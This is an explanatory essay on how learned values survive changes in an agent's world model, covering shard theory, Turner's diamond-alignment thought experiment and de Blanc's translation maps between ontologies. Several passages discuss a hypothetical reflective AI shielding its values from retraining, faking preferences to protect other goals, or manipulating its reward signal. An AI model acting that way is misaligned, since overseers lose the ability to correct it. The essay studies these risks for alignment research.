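# What happens to context-bound learned values when an agent's world model changes

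## What are context-bound values, and how can the world model beneath them change?

People, animals and some machines learn part of what they care about from reward. They learn it in terms of the concepts they have at the time, and those concepts change. A child learns to stand by "family" long before hearing of genes or adoption. A believer arranges a life around pleasing God and then stops believing. What happens to the value in such cases is an old question about people, and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) have also asked it about artificial agents. They call the worst case an "ontological crisis", a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In such a crisis, the agent adopts a new model of the world in which its goal is no longer defined.

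An agent's *world model* is the set of concepts and predictive machinery it uses to represent itself and its surroundings. A *concept* is a category in that model, such as "juice", "friend" or "alive"; some alignment writers call it an "abstraction". In psychology, *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes a concept as a mental unit roughly the size of a single word, which picks out things in the world and supports inferences about them. A concept's core properties explain its peripheral ones. A *context-bound value* is a learned value that depends on the world model both for when it is active and for what it is about.

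### How reward leaves a value behind

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, is a hypothesis about where such values come from. Their running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby is born with brain circuitry that releases reward when sugar touches its tongue, but it knows nothing about juice. At some point it flails, gets the pouch to its mouth and tastes sugar. Its brain then strengthens the computations that ran just before the reward (a step called credit assignment), including whatever crude recognition of a pouch contributed to the arm movement. The next time the baby sees a pouch, those computations are slightly more likely to run and move its arm. As the baby's world model grows to include things behind its back and adults who fetch things, the same computations come to favour longer plans, such as turning round or pointing at the kitchen.

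The result is a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Turner later described a similar process in an imagined AI whose trainers reward it for collecting diamonds.

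On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes an agent's values, not the thing the agent values. The baby develops an influence towards juice because "juice", or something near it, was the active concept when the reward arrived. Lawrence Chan's nine-thesis summary of shard theory, repeated in the forum post *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, likewise describes shards as generally being about concepts in the agent's world model rather than sensations or reward. It is still unclear how well this describes real brains. Pope would not say whether a single shard can both suggest plans and judge them, because he saw no evidence favouring either view.

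A standard learning algorithm makes the dependence on the world model easier to see. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, introduces Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, as an estimate of the reward to come. After every step it updates the number:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(S_t,A_t)=Q_{\text{old}}(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\left(R_{t+1}+\gamma\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)-Q_{\text{old}}(S_t,A_t)\right)$$

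Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action, $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. For example, the state could be "pouch in view" and the action "grab and suck". If the number starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, the sweet taste is worth 1 and nothing else of value follows, three drinks raise the number to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

Each of these numbers is assigned to a state, so the set of states has to be defined first. Aronowitz argues that this set is often a feature of the agent rather than its surroundings. For example, when two friends play tic-tac-toe, the experienced player treats the board and the running score as the state, while the novice's states include the wince on her opponent's face. They will play differently even if they are otherwise mentally identical. If an agent replaces its set of states with another, the numbers it has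 learned don't automatically apply to the new states.

Brains and large neural networks do not keep a literal table. In an encyclopedia entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 describe a reinforced shard as more likely to trigger again on similar cognitive inputs. Whether a shard triggers therefore still depends on how the agent represents situations, since that determines which ones count as similar.

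### The two dependencies

A shard's *activation context* is the set of situations, as the agent represents them, in which the shard affects decisions. Pope counts the agent's own thoughts among these situations. For example, a person might have a shard that activates during a rude train of thought and steers it elsewhere. He also uses activation contexts to explain why someone on a diet puts the Oreos out of sight. Hiding the packet makes sense if seeing it activates an otherwise dormant shard, but an agent with one fixed score for each outcome would have no reason to hide it.

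Contexts can also be broad. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that as a vegan he does let an abstract principle govern what he orders from a menu. Pope thought this was unusual but quite possible, and attributed it to a learned preference for applying the same principle everywhere.

The value also depends on the concept it is about. The juice shard makes the agent more likely to choose plans that end in juice, and the agent can identify those plans only through its world model.

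Either dependency can fail while the other holds. Suppose the child is now five and sorts the kitchen by occasion (breakfast, school, party) instead of by how things look. The pouches in the cupboard are now school things. When she looks straight at them on a Saturday, the juice shard stays inactive, because reward tied it to "pouch in view" and her world model no longer classifies what she sees that way. She still happily drinks juice if someone hands her a glass, so her concept of juice is intact and only the activation context has failed.

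The concept a shard values can also change while its activation context stays the same. The child still sees pouches as pouches, and the shard becomes active whenever one is in view. But she has learned to divide what she used to call juice into pressed fruit and sweetened, coloured water, and the shop sells a pouch of each. The shard now has no definite object, because her history of reward does not settle which drink it favours. Both tasted sweet, and she drank both without knowing there was a difference.

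### New facts and new concepts

Most learning changes neither dependency. When the child learns that the juice is in the fridge, or that today's pouch is empty, she changes her plans but not her concepts. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, Chi distinguishes conceptual change from this kind of learning, in which a student learns about a topic they knew nothing about or fills gaps in partial knowledge.

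An *ontology shift* is a change in which concepts the world model uses. Carey's example is a preschooler who insists that cars are alive. Carey thinks the child is not mistaken, because the belief is true of the child's own concept of "alive", which belongs to a different theory from the adult's. On her account, that theory is a kind of psychology in which animals are things that behave and people are the central example. Other psychologists credit preschoolers with an early biology instead. Correcting the child about individual cars would not be enough, because the concept itself has to change.

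Encountering something unfamiliar is not an ontology shift either. A toddler who has seen only red apples may hesitate over a green one even though her concepts have not changed. Machine-learning researchers would call the green apple "out of distribution", meaning unlike the examples the learner trained on. Her value may well misfire there, but she would need more experience with apples, not a new concept of fruit.

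The line between a new fact and a new concept is not always clear. Carey treats many differences between concepts as matters of degree. The shift she studies most closely, in children's ideas of persons and animals, runs roughly from age 4 to 12. The average student does not complete it until well into the second decade of life, so a child can spend years making judgments with a partly changed concept.

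### Kinds of ontology shift

The mildest kind of change is refinement, in which a concept covers roughly the same things as before but the agent changes its account of why they belong. Small children think a baby is a small, helpless animal. Later they think it is an animal's offspring, and see smallness and helplessness as side effects of that. A habit of being gentle with babies should change very little as a result, at least until the child learns about babies that aren't small, such as whale calves.

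Other concepts split. Carey reports that the young child's "family" divides into biological and social family, and "not alive" into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. She also describes how a teacher can bring about a split. Students who have not yet separated weight from density agree that a small enough piece of a grain of rice weighs nothing. The teacher then asks how pieces that weigh 0 grams can make up a pile that weighs 2. The students can't answer well using their old concept, so they have a reason to form separate concepts of weight and density.

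Categories can also merge. By age 10, or by 7 or 8 according to later estimates, children have combined animals and plants into a single category of living things. A girl who would never hurt an animal but pulls up daisies without a thought now has both in one category, and she may or may not start to feel bad about the daisies.

Sometimes a concept turns out to refer to nothing. For example, some children try to earn the approval of Father Christmas, who doesn't exist. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. He uses "model splintering" for any case in which the concepts underlying someone's goals break down, so the term covers concepts that split as well as concepts that turn out to refer to nothing.

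Finally, an agent can revise its idea of what it is. In Carey's account, young children treat a person as the standard example of a thing that behaves, while older children see people, themselves included, as one kind of animal among many. This kind of change can come from evidence or from *reflection*, the agent's reasoning about its own values, concepts and decision-making. It affects values that other kinds of shift may leave unchanged, such as pride or the wish to survive, because those values are partly about the agent itself.

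### Four outcomes and one test

The effect on the value is separate from the change in the concept and needs its own test. The test uses two lists of cases. Old cases are those the agent could represent and judge before the shift, and new cases are those the old concept left undecided or did not distinguish. An evaluator records the agent's verdicts on the old cases before the shift, then asks it to judge both lists afterwards.

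| Outcome | Old cases after the shift | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Same verdicts as before | Verdicts follow likeness to the old cases |
| Fragmentation | Conflicting verdicts, or no verdict in some cases | Conflicting verdicts, or none |
| Reinterpretation | Different verdicts in some cases, in line with a new concept | Verdicts follow the new concept |
| Lapse | No verdict, because nothing in the new world model answers to the old concept | No verdict |

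A woman has always helped her family without asking what a family is. Her old cases include her mother and an adopted cousin she grew up with. Then her concept splits into biological and social family, and a DNA test turns up a new case, a half-brother she has never met. If she goes on helping her mother and cousin, and decides about the half-brother by how much he is like them, her value has extended. If she now feels drawn both to blood relatives and to the people she grew up with, and is torn over the cousin, it has fragmented. If "family" has come to mean genetic relatives, so that she stops helping the cousin and thinks this is right, it has been reinterpreted. All three outcomes start from the same split, so knowing the kind of shift is not enough to predict the outcome. A lapse is hard to imagine here because the relatives still exist. The child who worked to please Father Christmas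 is a clearer example of one.

Most people would hope for extension. The essay *Extension & Universality* (2015) states a matching standard for knowledge. If the old concepts worked well, a new one should add to what the agent knows without invalidating it. For example, discovering strange physics at very large or very small scales should leave classical mechanics intact at moderate ones. But this standard settles less for values than it seems to. The half-brother is related by blood, as the mother is, but is otherwise like a stranger. Two people could agree on every old case and disagree about him, and both would count as having extended the value.

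The tester has to identify the cases independently of the agent's descriptions, since the descriptions are what changed. The agent's factual beliefs about each case should stay the same, because a child who refuses juice after learning that it has gone off has not changed her values. There should be no new reward between the two rounds, or the agent may have learned a new value. A missing verdict is ambiguous. If a reminder brings back the old verdict, the value was intact but its activation context had failed, which counts as fragmentation. If the reminder brings out a different verdict, that points to reinterpretation.

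A value may include more than the verdicts a person gives. Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist and disavowed the rule that separates meat from dairy. She sees nothing wrong with a cheeseburger, but she still divides her days at sunset and plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, because the old values survive in how she divides up her options. A test that only asked her to judge finished dishes would miss this and suggest that she had lost those values.

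## Why does shard theory expect a learned value to survive new concepts?

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) gives the fullest argument that a learned value can survive new concepts. It describes a hypothetical training run in which an AI might come to care about diamonds while it is simple and still care about them after becoming far more intelligent. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values, and he admits that he invented the details. In the version on his own site, where he writes as TurnTrout, he says the AI only has to make a great many diamonds, even if it also kills everyone. In December 2022 he added that he was not trying to build an agent that maximises only diamonds, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

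### From a pretrained concept to a values handshake

A large neural network first learns to predict images, text and other data, and forms concepts as it does so, including one for diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner puts more diamonds than usual into both sets of data, so the network probably has a clear diamond concept before it receives any reward.

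The trainers then reward the robot whenever it goes near a diamond. They use a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when followed by reward and less likely when followed by a penalty. The network already represents diamonds, so Turner expects the easiest change to be something like "if there is a diamond, move towards it".

A rule such as "go to shiny objects" would earn the same reward as going to diamonds. To rule it out, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object or some small object, and penalise the robot for approaching. They could also inspect the network and adjust the scenes until only its diamond feature separates the cases to approach from the cases to avoid. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials, held before the agent knows that anyone is training it, so it can't fake a preference for diamonds to protect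 some other goal. Nate Soares (So8res) doubts that training would produce a diamond shard at all. In a comment on Soares's *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), Turner called this more a research question than a fatal flaw.

The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to chess and difficult mazes, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. The trainers also reward the agent for taking a 50% chance of five diamonds and penalise it for taking two for certain. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the agent towards wanting more diamonds. The agent also develops shards for seeking power, winning games, pleasing people and getting reward itself, but the diamond shard grows strongest because every reward arrives near a diamond. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning to predict its surroundings, and its world model gains concepts.

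Eventually the agent starts to model itself, because it can't predict what it will see next without predicting what it will do. Turner compares the agent to someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is close by. If she doesn't know this about herself and plans to walk past the bag on her way out, she will wrongly predict that she'll leave without eating any. In the same way, the agent learns which situations activate which shards, and later how training changes those shards.

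A reflective agent can notice where its shards interfere with each other. Suppose the agent sees some nearby diamonds, which activates a part of its diamond shard that favours looking at them. It goes to look and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first and looking afterwards would have been better for both purposes. Turner expects a reflective agent to change itself to stop making such mistakes. He calls the result a *values handshake*, in which the shards active at the time settle on a single policy, which becomes a utility function (a fixed scoring of outcomes) that applies in every situation. His best guess is that, above some minimum, a shard's influence on the agreed policy is roughly proportional to its strength.

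The agent's world model changes a great deal between the first trials and the handshake, but Turner gives three reasons to think the diamond value lasts.

### A typical diamond needs no definition

Turner thinks the agent would not need a precise definition of a diamond that specifies its purity and arrangement of atoms. The more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby, the more likely the robot is to approach, so the agent steers towards typical diamonds. If the same shard still controls its behaviour when it is smarter, it will steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds. Turner points out that some people also come to value diamonds without a precise definition.

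This assumes that the network's diamond concept resembles the human one. For that, Turner relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different minds tend to form many of the same concepts. It also assumes that reward attached to that concept and not a similar one. Pope, in a comment on Turner's post, expected the agent to have a large collection of shards, each with a slightly different interpretation of "diamond". He thought the agent would probably prefer cut and polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, because the people who label the examples think of diamonds as pieces of art.

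Even if the agent has learned the right concept, the argument only covers familiar cases. An agent that seeks out typical diamonds has no reason to stop valuing a gemstone when it learns that the stone is a lattice of carbon atoms. But it may learn that manufacturers coat drill bits with a thin film of diamond. The film is chemically like a gemstone but has none of the qualities a jeweller looks for, and the agent's history doesn't determine which kind of similarity matters. The argument also depends on the new world model still containing a diamond concept for the shard to use.

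### Reward keeps crediting the old concept

As the agent learns more, it will form concepts that its trainers don't have, and one of these might replace "diamond" as what it values. Turner thinks continued reward will prevent this. When the agent uses its diamond concept to find a diamond and earns a reward, credit assignment strengthens the computations responsible, including the diamond concept. A newer concept gets little credit because the agent was already succeeding without it.

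A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the agent predicts reward by adding up a weight $w_i$ for each concept that is active, and after each trial it changes every active weight by the same amount:

$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\left(R-\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_j\right)$$

As in Q-learning, $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose each diamond gives a reward of 1, and the weight on "diamond" has reached 0.875 by the time the agent learns the new concept "carbon lattice". Only 0.125 of the reward is still unpredicted. If both concepts are active at every diamond, they split this remainder equally and end at 0.9375 and 0.0625. If the agent had learned both concepts before the first reward, each would have ended at 0.5, so the old concept dominates only because it came first. Turner's agent is a large network with a different learning rule, so its weights would not match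 this calculation exactly.

An older concept, such as "diamond", loses its advantage over a newer one, such as "carbon lattice", when the newer one predicts reward better. Suppose the trainers add glass fakes that activate "diamond" but not "carbon lattice", and give no reward for approaching them. Each fake lowers the weight on "diamond", and each real stone then raises both weights to make up the difference. After enough trials, the weight on "diamond" falls to 0 and the weight on "carbon lattice" rises to 1. Continued reward therefore maintains the weight on the concept that best predicts reward, which may not be the older one.

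The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought this could ruin the plan. Human trainers will sometimes reward the robot for approaching a fake that has fooled them too. "Looks like a diamond" predicts those rewards better than "diamond" does, so a shard based on looks would gain strength and win whenever the two conflicted. Pope replied that learning systems are bad at working out the hidden causes of their own rewards. People, for example, learn about their reward circuitry from neuroscience rather than from experience. Wentworth partly accepted this but said the agent only has to pick up simple patterns in its trainers' mistakes, which doesn't require understanding the trainers.

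Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much damage a few mistakes would do. Turner expected the strength of the diamond value to fall smoothly as mistakes increased. He thought rewards for fakes would count for little beside all the others, including those from video games in which the agent collects diamonds. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount of information it predicts correctly, so even a handful of exploitable mistakes could put the wrong shard in control. He later said the exact rate was not essential to his argument. Neither offered a measurement, but Turner withdrew his claim that the diamond concept would classify the training examples perfectly and said the exchange had left him a little more worried.

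This protection lasts only as long as the reward does, so nothing strengthens the old concept if the agent's concepts change after training. Another commenter wondered whether, even during training, reward would hold back stranger and more effective concepts, or whether only the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept would do so. Turner agreed that it might not work the way he had described.

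### A reflective agent rejects plans that lose diamonds

An agent that understands its own training can predict how its values will change. If it expects a plan to make it care less about diamonds, it also expects a future with fewer diamonds, so it rejects the plan. Turner imagines precautions the agent could take, such as testing each update on an isolated copy of itself and setting tripwires that restore an earlier version if its interest in diamonds weakens. People can't do this, but an AI that can read and edit its own network might be able to.

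Reflection does not protect everything an agent has learned. On AXRP, Pope said that people want to stay good, but would not mind a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. In Turner's story, the agent protects its concern for diamonds because diamonds already matter most to it when it starts to reflect. If the power-seeking shard had been strongest at that point, the agent would have protected its pursuit of power for the same reason.

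The order of events therefore matters. One commenter suggested that the agent might notice its trainers' mistakes early and exploit them, strengthening a rival value until it overtook the diamond shard. Or the agent might first come to endorse its diamond value, foresee this danger and avoid exploiting the mistakes. Someone who replied accepted the logic but expected agents to learn about the mistakes long before they could control their own training. Others thought control would be easy, since the agent would mostly just have to keep looking for diamonds.

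An agent may also foresee a change in its values and still fail to prevent it. Another commenter described deciding not to open a web page because it would shift their values in a way they didn't endorse, and sometimes opening it anyway. An agent could also pass its own tests even though its values have changed. The same commenter imagined an update after which the AI stops pursuing diamonds whenever it sees a red object. The AI might miss this flaw if it doesn't understand its own workings well enough.

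The argument is weakest where the world model itself changes. The agent predicts "fewer diamonds" using its current concepts, which is good enough for judging a plan to let someone reward it for rubies. But if it is considering a new physics in which no category lines up with "diamond", it can only predict whether adopting that physics would lead it to make fewer diamonds if it can recognise a diamond in the new terms, and it may not be able to. Much of its learning also involves no plan that it could reject, because its concepts change while it is trying to predict what comes next. Turner expects the agent to want to keep its diamond concept if it still needs it, but he lists a related problem as open, namely whether an AI's value of being near diamonds would still activate after it discovered that it was running on a server farm and not in a robot body.

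### Values without a perfect concept

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) argues that a value can last even if the concept behind it is imperfect. He imagines someone whose value for candy consists of a few thousand small rules. One makes her reach for candy when she looks straight at it, one makes her plan to get some when she is hungry and low on sugar, and one makes her mouth water when she hears the word. If she lost the last rule, or if it began to respond to "sweets" instead of "candy", she would still value candy. But if flowers replaced candy in all her rules, she would eat flowers when hungry.

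Turner concludes that the core concept only has to stay roughly the same, since two people can have slightly different concepts of candy and both value it. The value is also more likely to remain a big part of someone's life if it strongly affects decisions in many kinds of situation that come up often. A failure in a rare context may do little harm. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and is somewhere else, he will avoid the house and try to fix the problem.

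A value that activates in many contexts is better protected against losing some of those contexts than against a change in the concept it is about. If a new world model removes the triggers for 100 of 1,000 rules, the other 900 still work. But all 1,000 rules depend on the same concept of candy, so if the agent splits or discards that concept, they all lose their object at once. Wentworth similarly thought that conditions that cause one imperfect diamond shard to fail would probably cause many others to fail in the same way, so having many would be less of a safeguard than it seems.

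Critics who demand a perfect concept are usually thinking of an agent that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of an error in the scoring, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. A flawed diamond concept would then lead the agent to something that scores better than any diamond. Turner agrees that this would be disastrous, but he thinks valuing something is different from maximising a score. He imagines a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and so gains from any plan that fools her, and another who wants to work hard, and would only be hindered by fooling himself about it. Similarly, someone who values time with friends doesn't look for the plan that would seem most convincingly like time with friends, because she expects it would leave her daydreaming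 alone.

A commenter on the diamond post questioned how an agent thinking long and hard about what to do differs from searching for a plan that will fool the agent. If an agent considers enough plans, it seems bound to find some that exploit its errors. Turner was confident that there is a difference, but said he did not yet have a rule for which high-scoring plans an agent would refuse to think through. The question is more pressing after an ontology shift, because new concepts let the agent imagine plans unlike anything in its training. The values handshake makes the question harder still, because it leaves the agent with one utility function for every situation, which looks much more like the scoring Turner was trying to avoid.

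### Does early learning still matter in a large network?

A comment on the post pointed out that Turner's story depends repeatedly on *path-dependence*, meaning that what a network learns early affects what it learns later. If the diamond shard did not shape later learning, there would be little reason to expect training to build on it when the network learned a better concept. The commenter was unsure how path-dependence works in neural networks but suspected that it fades as they grow. In a larger network, each update makes a smaller change, and the network stays in a region where the effects of updates are closer to adding up, so their order matters less.

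The commenter's account of why large networks generalise well suggests the same conclusion. According to this account, a large network strengthens every internal hypothesis that helps to explain the reward, instead of developing the one that succeeded first. A pretrained network may already have a diamond concept, a gem concept and several concepts that no person has, and early rewards could strengthen all of them. That is closer to the version of the example above in which both concepts ended at 0.5.

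The commenter also gave reasons to doubt this objection. Developers usually train larger networks on more data, and the extra updates could restore the path-dependence that the smaller steps removed. Changing the step size might do this too. Successful parts of the network might also take over unsuccessful parts early in training and reuse them. The successful parts would then influence more of the network, learn faster and leave competing parts less and less room to recover. That would produce the effect Turner needs, but the commenter did not know whether it happens at very large scale.

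The commenter also found it suspicious that real training would depart from ideal reasoning in just the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true is not a reason for something to fail. He said effective learning methods may well have convenient properties, especially if people have the same properties because of how they learn. This is a fair answer to the suspicion, but it doesn't address the size of the network.

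Turner's post quotes some evidence about training order. *Let's Agree to Agree* found that neural networks learn the examples in common datasets in a similar order, and that more powerful networks learn the same examples as weaker ones before learning others. Turner takes this as a sign that researchers can learn about the early training of much larger networks by experimenting on today's. But a shared order doesn't show that what a network learns first limits what it learns next. Networks could all learn easy examples before hard ones simply because they are easier, and a different order could still lead to the same concepts, in which case an early diamond shard would have no lasting advantage.

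### The gap between reflexes and bargaining

Another commenter agreed that shard theory improved on earlier pictures of learned agents but thought it left a gap. In the theory, a shard starts as a reflex, such as going to a diamond if there is one, and later can foresee threats to itself and negotiate. The commenter asked what happens in between. Researchers already expected AI systems to begin as collections of crude rules and end as capable agents, without knowing how. Shard theory seemed to leave the same question unanswered about the shards inside an agent.

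Turner answered that the hole was smaller than this but "still substantial". He pointed to the baby with the juice pouch, whose habit of grabbing juice grows into longer plans as her world model grows. She does badly if she turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back again, so learning favours plans that consistently combine her shards' "bids", Turner's term for their influences for or against a plan. He did not think mature shards were quite rational agents, and said he was confused about the ways in which they were and weren't like agents.

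This matters because the three arguments apply to different stages. An agent needs only a reflex tied to a concept to steer towards typical diamonds, but it must be able to predict its own future values to reject plans that would lose diamonds. If the value comes to be about something else between those stages, the reflective agent will protect the wrong thing.

In the essay on imperfect values, Turner sketches a planner that might sit between a world model and a learned value. It starts with a plan to do nothing, and a diamond shard evaluates the consequences that the world model predicts. The planner then generates five small changes to the plan, adopts the first one that leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Turner warns that the sketch leaves a lot out. It has only one shard, so it can't show how several would bargain. It also assumes that the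 diamond shard can evaluate whatever the world model predicts. If the world model described consequences in new concepts, the shard would need some way to identify diamonds in those descriptions, and the sketch doesn't provide one.

Turner never published a full account of the missing stages. He later wrote that he had got stuck before moving past introductory material and decided to look for results in experiments instead.

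## When can a value be translated exactly into a new world model?

Turner's planner needs a way to find diamonds in a prediction that doesn't use the concept of a diamond. A *translation map*, a function from the states of the new world model to the states of the old, would provide one. The agent could look up the old state that corresponds to a new state and give the new state the old state's score. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a method for constructing such maps. His agents are much simpler than Turner's, with no shards, only a utility function that gives each state a fixed score, and a world model that fits into a few small tables. This makes it possible to calculate how changing the model affects a goal.

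De Blanc first considers avoiding translation by defining the agent's goal in terms of what it senses, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, as it tries to maximise the values arriving in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent built to maximise a signal may manipulate the signal instead.

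### A map that lets each model simulate the other

De Blanc's world models are *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the current state. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the possible moves. An output matrix $A$ lists the probabilities of each observation in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same available actions and observations.

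The translation map $\phi$ can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The agent scores a new state $s$ by averaging over the old states $o$:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

$U$ is the old utility function and $U'$ is its translation, which de Blanc writes as $U\circ\phi$.

Any table of probabilities would give the agent some score for every new state, so the difficulty is choosing a good table. De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are nearly identical, $\phi$ should pair their states almost one to one. He borrows bisimulation from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ though it may not exactly undo $\phi$.

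Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of an action in the new model. It could translate its current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back. If the two maps are good, this detour should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc's method chooses the two maps that make the total error as small as possible:

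$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of each matrix. It is zero when the two match.

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, and these terms can't be computed for his own example because the matrix dimensions don't match. In his prose, he correctly requires $A_0\phi$ to be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to be close to $A_0$. The formula above follows his prose.

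In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that it was premature to look for a specific algorithm. Another liked the idea of matching the models' behaviour but saw no reason to choose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if the two distributions are swapped.

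### Four cells become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The table gives the best version of $\phi$ that he found.

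| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column represents a new cell, and its entries are the probabilities that the new cell corresponds to each old cell. The new end cells match the old ones, and the new middle cell corresponds about equally to the two old inner cells. De Blanc's goal scores 1 in the fourth old cell and 0 elsewhere, so its translation is the last row. The goal has carried over intact, because the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

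He doesn't work out the other possible goals, but each one is another row of the table. A goal at the second old cell spreads over two new cells, and this changes what the agent does. The agent can't stand still except at a wall, so in the old corridor it could be in its goal cell at most every other step, and it had no reason to prefer stepping out to the left or to the right. In the new corridor, stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 earns an average of about 0.75 per step, while stepping between cells 1 and 2 earns 0.5. The agent now always steps out to the right, a preference that comes entirely from the translation.

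The right-end goal is an easy case because the agent can observe when it has reached the right end. Multiplying $A_0$ by $\phi$ gives $A_1$ exactly, apart from rounding, so the observations alone determine how the two ends are mapped. The observations don't distinguish the inner cells, so the map has to place those by how the agent moves between them. De Blanc's method therefore succeeded on a goal that the agent could also have defined through its senses.

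The four-cell model is also a poor simulator of the five-cell corridor. An agent that steps right from the left wall should arrive in new cell 2, but simulating the step through the old model puts it there with a probability of only 0.715 and in new cell 3 with a probability of 0.270. Translating the new middle cell into the old model and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc's observation that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original does hold for the end cells.

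His program found the maps by hill climbing, which starts with random values and keeps making small changes as long as they reduce the error. It stopped at several local optima, where no small change helped but a different map might have been better. The map above is the best result of ten runs. An agent that stopped at another optimum would have had a different map and possibly a different goal.

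De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when the states are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values, since they go through ontological crises too.

One critic quibbled that an agent rarely needs to search for the map, because the evidence for a new model usually supplies it. Special relativity, for example, included both a speed limit and a rule for combining velocities under that limit. In the corridor, an agent that found the extra cell by walking would presumably remember where it was. The critic's larger quibble concerns goals that ought to vary smoothly, and it arises even when the map is perfect.

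Another commenter doubted that some agents would have a crisis. If designers write an AI's prior (its probabilities before it sees any evidence) and its utility function in the same ontology, the AI can never abandon that ontology, because it has no other hypotheses to move to. It either becomes more and more confused or models what it observes using the concepts it has. For example, an agent that can only represent corridors with four cells might decide that some of its steps fail. Its utility function still applies without translation, but it may no longer correspond to what the designers had in mind. A trained network can form new concepts, so it could still have a crisis.

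### New concepts that subdivide old ones

The middle cell causes trouble because it corresponds to parts of two old cells. If every new concept lies entirely inside one old concept, each new state has exactly one old state to take its score from, so every value carries over exactly. For example, if the agent had learned instead that each of its four cells consists of two half-cells, a goal at the second cell would become a goal at both of its halves, each with the full score.

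De Blanc's search might still miss this map, because it also requires the two models to predict the same movements, and a step from the left half of a cell to the right half stays within the cell. A map can preserve the old scores even if the old model can't simulate the new one.

An exact translation settles only the cases that the old concepts covered. Under such a translation, the child who learns to tell two kinds of juice apart would value both equally. This agrees with all her old judgments, but she may well want to prefer one, and the translation provides no basis for that preference.

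The critic's larger quibble is that an exact translation may not best serve the agent's purpose. Suppose an agent believes the world is a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position by its number, so it wants to reach the far end. It then discovers that there are really 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten inside each old one. The exact translation gives each new position the value of the old one that contains it. Positions 50 to 59 are all worth 5, so the agent gains nothing by walking from 50 to 59, even though this takes it closer to the far end. A value that rose steadily would suit its purpose better. The critic proposes considering every utility function whose average over each group of ten equals the old score, and preferring those that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. One such function is the line $x/10-0.45$, where $x$ is the new position.

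A reply pointed out that de Blanc's map can spread a new state over several old ones, which would smooth out the steps. For example, the middle cell of the corridor is worth about half. But an agent needs a further preference about how to smooth its values this way, and the old scores don't contain one.
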